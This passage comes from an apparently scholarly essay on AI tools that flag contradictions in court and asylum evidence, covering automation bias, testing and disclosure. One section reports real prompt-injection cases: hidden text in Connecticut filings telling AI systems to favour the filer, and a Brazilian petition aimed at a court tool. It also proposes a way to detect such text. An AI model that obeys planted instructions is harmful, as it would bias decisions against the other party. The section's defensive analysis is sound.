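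$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Z(H) + Z(F)\right]$$

*H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations. A lower *c* means the person needs less evidence to accept a theme. People's *c* was 0.19 lower when they saw a recommendation than when they worked alone, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. Letting people explore other interpretations did not remove the effect if they also saw a recommendation. Showing evidence without a recommendation lowered *c* by 0.09, which could be due to chance.

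For example, suppose a person starts at 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's analysis, and their ability to tell real themes from false ones is 1 on the usual scale. Lowering *c* by 0.34 would raise the share of real themes they accept from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes from about 5% to 9%. If adjudicators reacted in the same way to software that marked witnesses as unreliable, they would catch more liars but disbelieve nearly twice as many honest people. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task were no less affected. However, their participants were solving word puzzles, and the difference between 0.09 and 0.19 could be due to chance.

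In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to do a task closer to legal work, reporting illegal social media posts under the correct legal provision. One AI assistant highlighted a single provision and gave a reason, while another gave arguments for and against several provisions.

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
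|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The five-point difference when the AI was right could be chance, but the 28-point difference when it was wrong almost certainly was not. The second assistant still made the wrong provision look strongest, so its advantage came from presenting alternatives. Most of the benefit came in cases where the wrong suggestion was plausible, because people often noticed irrelevant ones anyway.

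Leaving out the recommendation slows decisions. In the word experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. Some users also dislike having to interpret the output. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of software for medical emergencies, a clinician complained about a "medium risk" rating, asking "is it recommended, or is it not?" That complaint is reasonable in an emergency room, but an adjudicator usually has more time, and answering the equivalent question is the adjudicator's job. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) argues more generally that tools for reasoning should stop before the conclusion.

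No credibility score has yet proved accurate on real testimony, which weakens the objection that withholding scores deprives adjudicators of accurate information. The Social Security Administration used its predictions to order the queue but withheld them from adjudicators. A model that proposed findings would also tend to hide conflict in the evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, even the two open-weight models (models anyone can download) had often listed evidence against the side they picked, in 27 of 58 cases for one and 13 of 37 for the other.

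### Preparing the flags

The software should compare the documents before it summarises or drafts anything. This separate check adds one more request per case and some false alarms. In Sadowski and Chudziak's tax test, the check wrongly reported a contradiction in 0–5.5% of the consistent cases, depending on the model. A check before the hearing will miss conflicts with documents that arrive later, so the software should repeat it whenever a party files something new.

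The same experiment shows why a tool should check for missing evidence against a fixed list. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked whether the facts were sufficient, the models classified 80% of the original cases as incomplete, although every case had a known answer. They flagged missing details that a strict reader might want, such as the taxpayer's age or itemised deductions. A tool that worked this way would find something missing from nearly every asylum claim.

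Publishing the expected-evidence list lets parties prepare and lets lawyers challenge unfair entries. But officials may treat the listed items as requirements. US law can allow an asylum seeker to win on credible testimony alone, and an official with a list of eight documents might forget that. Each entry should therefore give the reason for expecting the item and state whether the law requires it. Someone also has to update the list when the law or record-keeping practices change.

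To examine both sides alike, the software should apply the same rules and the same tolerance for discrepancies to every witness and document. In the warehouse case, the software should check the supervisor's times against the gate log as carefully as it checks the worker's date against the medical report. In an asylum case the applicant may be the only witness, but the software should still check the authority's records, for example by comparing the interview transcript with the recording to look for anything the interpreter left out.

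Treating both sides the same way is not always fair. The prosecution has to prove its case in a criminal trial, so a list of documents that the defendant failed to produce could wrongly suggest that he had to prove his innocence. The expected-evidence list for a criminal case should therefore cover only what the prosecution needs, though the software should still compare the documents that each side files.

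### Instructions hidden in filed documents

Parties have already hidden instructions for AI in court filings. In 2026 a Connecticut court noticed extra white space in two filings by a plaintiff, Matthew Elliott. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes the court as explaining that the space contained nearly invisible instructions for any AI system to produce output favouring him. The court sanctioned Elliott even though it does not use AI, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026).

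The judge compared the hidden text to an improper private communication with the court, because the other side cannot see it or respond. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an article about the order by the law firm Holland & Hart, notes that he still welcomed litigants' use of AI to prepare filings.

In a similar case in May 2026, a Brazilian labour court's AI tool, Galileu, detected an attempt to manipulate it in a petition and alerted the judge, according to a court statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). One detection does not show how many hidden instructions such a tool would miss.

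The software should treat everything in a filed document as evidence to compare and never as a command. Telling a language model to do this does not work reliably, because it receives commands and documents as the same kind of text. A separate program could extract the text stored in each file, read images of its pages, and compare the two. If words appeared only in the stored text, the program would quote them in a notice to the adjudicator and both parties.

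This comparison would cause some false alarms. A scanned page often has an invisible layer of machine-read text that makes it searchable, and any reading errors in that layer would look like hidden words. The notice should therefore describe the text without accusing anyone. The comparison would also miss an instruction in small but visible print.

A technical note by CIJMG (2026), a Brazilian judicial body, calls the judge's own careful conduct the most effective barrier to such manipulation. Care helped in Connecticut, where the white space looked odd, but it would not help a judge who saw only a list of flags from which some were missing.

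### Using the flags at the hearing

An adjudicator who reads the main statements before opening the flags can form a first impression without the software's influence. There is little direct evidence that this works, and Chen and colleagues' diabetes experiment suggests that it is not enough by itself. Participants answered each question alone before seeing the AI's suggestion, but when the suggestion was wrong, they abandoned a correct first answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). A flag should be easier to resist than those suggestions because it does not suggest an answer.

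Reading the file before seeing the AI's flags also loses much of the time the AI saves, and no adjudicator could read every page of a very large file. A compromise, also untested, is to read the witness statements first and list the facts the parties dispute, without recording a view on anyone's honesty. The adjudicator would then be less committed to an early impression and would have a basis for deciding which flags are material.

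The parties should receive the flags early enough to answer them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) recommends telling parties when AI has influenced a judgment and possibly giving them the AI's report. Disclosing contradiction flags also follows from a legal principle that predates AI, that a witness should normally have a chance to explain before a court rejects their evidence. The parties also need to see the flags because they are often the only people who can correct a false one.

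A dishonest witness who is told about a flag in advance could use the time to invent an explanation. Witnesses in many civil cases can already do this, because the parties exchange statements before trial and their lawyers look for conflicts. If surprise matters, the adjudicator could hear the witness's account first and raise the flag later in the same hearing. A list of 40 flags may be too much for someone without a lawyer to answer, so the adjudicator should tell that person which ones could affect the decision.

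If the software finds nothing, it should still report what it searched. For a larger file, the notice might read:

> The software could not read pages 41–46, which are handwritten. It compared only dates, times and places on the other 206 pages and found no conflict. In tests on similar files, it found about 6 in 10 planted conflicts.

The notice puts the unread pages first because the adjudicator can do something about them. It may not prevent false reassurance, since people tend to skip standard warnings after seeing them many times. The notice takes little work to produce, but its last sentence can be included only if the court has tested the software.

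### Reasons and records

"The system flagged his evidence as inconsistent" is never an adequate reason for disbelief in a written decision. The adjudicator should cite the conflicting passages and the witness's answer. For example, the decision might say, "The supervisor says that he left at 13:30, but his card was used to exit at 14:40. He told me that a colleague carried it out, and the colleague denied this." An appeal court can assess those reasons without knowing that the adjudicator used software.

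Written reasons can be good even when the person who wrote them relied too much on the software. In the experiment on illegal posts, Sekwenz and colleagues asked trained assessors to rate participants' written reasons. Participants did not write reliably better reasons with either assistant than they did alone, and the ratings did not reliably fall when the AI was wrong. People can therefore choose the wrong provision and still defend it about as well as usual. An appeal judge may be unable to tell from a decision that a mistaken flag influenced it.

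The software should keep a log of the documents it searched, the versions of the software and the expected-evidence list, every flag, and when the adjudicator and the parties received each flag. If a party later discovers that the software confused two people with the same name, the log would show whether the adjudicator received the resulting flag before deciding.

Recording more than this could do harm. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with recommendations, especially if the patient's record preserved the advice. An adjudicator with the same worry might accept doubtful flags to be safe, so the log should not require a click to "accept" or "reject" each flag. If the court also records which pages adjudicators open, it should use that data only to evaluate the software. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers promise not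 to use such data to assess staff performance.

### A test before adoption

A court or tribunal should test the software on its own closed files before using it in live cases. The test would have two parts, one for the accuracy of the flags and one for their effect on decisions.

For the first part, staff would add conflicts to copies of real files and remove documents from them. They would vary the wording, include hedges such as "I think" and "about", and place some conflicts in passages that look unimportant. Removing a fact completely is difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried it with clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A tester who removes the first-aider's affidavit would need to look for copies and attachments, but leave the employer's reference to it.

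The files will also contain real conflicts that nobody planted. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. If the testers assumed the original files were consistent, they would count some correct flags as false. At least two people should therefore review each file without seeing the software's output, and then check every flag that does not match a planted problem.

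The results should give recall and precision separately for contradictions and gaps, for interpreted testimony and testimony in the language of the court, and for parties with and without lawyers. Suppose the software finds four real conflicts in each file, but its precision is 80% for ordinary testimony and 40% for interpreted testimony. A typical file would then have one false flag if the testimony was ordinary and six if it was interpreted. An average would hide that witnesses who use interpreters would have to answer six times as many unfounded questions.

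Each group needs enough planted conflicts for a useful estimate. If recall is about 80% and the court wants to know it to within 10 percentage points, the usual 95% calculation gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.1^2} \approx 62$$

for each group. The four combinations of interpreted or not and represented or not would need about 250 conflicts, and the same number of gaps. Several conflicts in one file tend to be easy or hard together, so the real requirement would be higher.

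The second part would compare outcomes with and without the tool. The court could randomly choose some live cases to receive flags and handle the rest as usual, planting nothing in either group. It would measure how often adjudicators disbelieved each type of party, whether they asked about the conflicts, how long the cases took and how many appeals succeeded. *Man and machine* points out that experiments simplify the information real judges face, while studies of real courts make it hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Random selection in live cases reduces both problems. It also avoids the weakness in the studies of Insight, where staff chose whether to use the program.

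Some parties may object to being part of an experiment, but giving the software to every adjudicator without testing it first would also be an experiment, with no comparison group. The court should tell the parties about the experiment, apply the same rights of reply in both groups, and decide in advance which results would end it, such as a sharp rise in how often adjudicators disbelieve unrepresented parties.

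Even a good trial of the flags cannot show who was telling the truth. If adjudicators disbelieved 30% of asylum seekers without flags and 36% with them, they might have caught more lies or rejected more honest people. A staged experiment with known liars could help distinguish these explanations. Until there is one, reviewers who cannot see the flags should read a sample of decisions from both groups and check whether the evidence supports the reasons.

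### Does choosing what to flag already judge materiality?

The most serious objection is that the software cannot point out mismatches without also choosing which ones to show. A large file contains too many for anyone to read, so the software has to leave some out, and which ones it should leave out depends on what could affect the result. That selection then shapes how the adjudicator sees the case, and the adjudicator may never learn what was left out. If this is right, the software takes over part of the judgment about materiality, even if its wording is neutral.

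Models' own sense of importance is a poor basis for the selection. Fox and colleagues compared how two leading models graded the importance of the same clinical details. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The models scored only 0.18, compared with 0.66 in a test that included a written guide to the grades. That second test used different models and a different set of details, so the guide may not explain the whole improvement. Still, if a court told its software to "flag the important contradictions", the list could depend heavily on which model the court had bought.

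The best approach is to select flags using broad rules that apply equally to all witnesses and are written and published before the case. For example, the software might flag every difference of more than 15 minutes between stated times, every conflict of date or place, and every disagreement about who was present. It would list the flags in page order instead of by importance. The adjudicator could filter them by disputed issue and remove the filter at any time.

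A 15-minute threshold still involves judgment, because it treats a 10-minute difference as unimportant, and 10 minutes may decide an alibi case. But a general rule applies to both sides, and a party can see it and ask for an exception, whereas a model's choice in an individual case is much harder to challenge.

Broad rules produce more false flags. In the earlier example, a file has 200 claims and ten real contradictions, and the tool finds 80% of contradictions and wrongly flags 1% of other pairs. Suppose a narrow filter passes 500 pairs, including six of the contradictions, while a broad one passes 3,000, including all ten.

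| | Real contradictions flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | About 5 | About 5 | 49% |
| Broad filter | 8 | About 30 | 21% |

The broad filter finds about three more real contradictions but also raises 25 more false flags. At a minute per flag, checking the whole list would take 38 minutes instead of 10. That is little time in a case that depends on several days of testimony, but court staff with four minutes per file could not do it. At the 4.5% false-flag rate in the *CaseFacts* comparisons, the broad filter would produce about 135 false flags, and few adjudicators would read them all.

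Many flags would be correct but trivial. Broad flagging is especially risky under the US asylum statute, which lets an adjudicator rely on inconsistencies that do not go to the heart of the claim. The reply to the materiality objection is therefore strongest where adjudicators have time to check the flags and the law gives minor inconsistencies little weight.

### The cases for narrower use, no use and going further

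A tribunal that cannot meet those conditions could use the software in more limited ways. It could check only whether cited documents are in the file, which requires no judgment about any witness. It could also compare a draft decision with the evidence and flag documents the draft does not address. Or it could give the software's flags to the parties and let them choose which to raise. This keeps irrelevant conflicts away from the adjudicator, but it favours parties with good lawyers, so the tribunal would need to help the others.

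There is also a case for not using the software at all, because it makes contradictions easy to find but doesn't show where accounts agree. An adjudicator might see four conflicts in the worker's evidence and miss the twenty details that match other documents. Listing the matches too would give a fairer picture, but it would make the output much longer, and some accounts agree only because one person copied another. Contradictions are weak evidence about honesty, so drawing more attention to them could make credibility findings worse.

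This argument is strongest where the witness has told the story many times through interpreters and the official has little time to ask about the differences. A tribunal should also avoid the software if it cannot show the flags to both sides, or if the flags are much less precise for one group of witnesses in the test. Careful reading is probably enough for a five-document file like the warehouse case.

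Some people would instead let software decide more. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann on how judges apply the law, this time with a language model. The model reached the legally correct outcome every time, while judges had done so 52% of the time. *Judge AI* (2026) used an appeal in a war crimes case and found that GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than judges did and was less influenced by sympathy for the defendant. If human adjudicators depart from the law this often, limiting software to flagging problems could leave many people with the wrong result.

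These experiments give a serious reason to use AI to check how judges apply the law. They provide little evidence about credibility, because the researchers supplied the facts and measured whether the model followed the rules. An asylum official usually has to decide what happened before any rule can settle the claim. *Judge AI* also gives reasons for caution about using AI on questions of law. A model that reproduces past decisions may not decide unusual cases as judges would, and its explanation may not describe how it reached the result. The paper suggests judges' review of government agencies' decisions as a possible model for their use of AI.

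A smaller step would be to let a flag include other passages that bear on the conflict. If the supervisor wrote elsewhere that he returned for his keys, the adjudicator should see that sentence beside the gate log. The software would quote it without concluding that it explains the conflict. Before offering a credibility finding, the software would need to outperform adjudicators who have the full file and can question the witness, tested on cases where researchers know who is lying.
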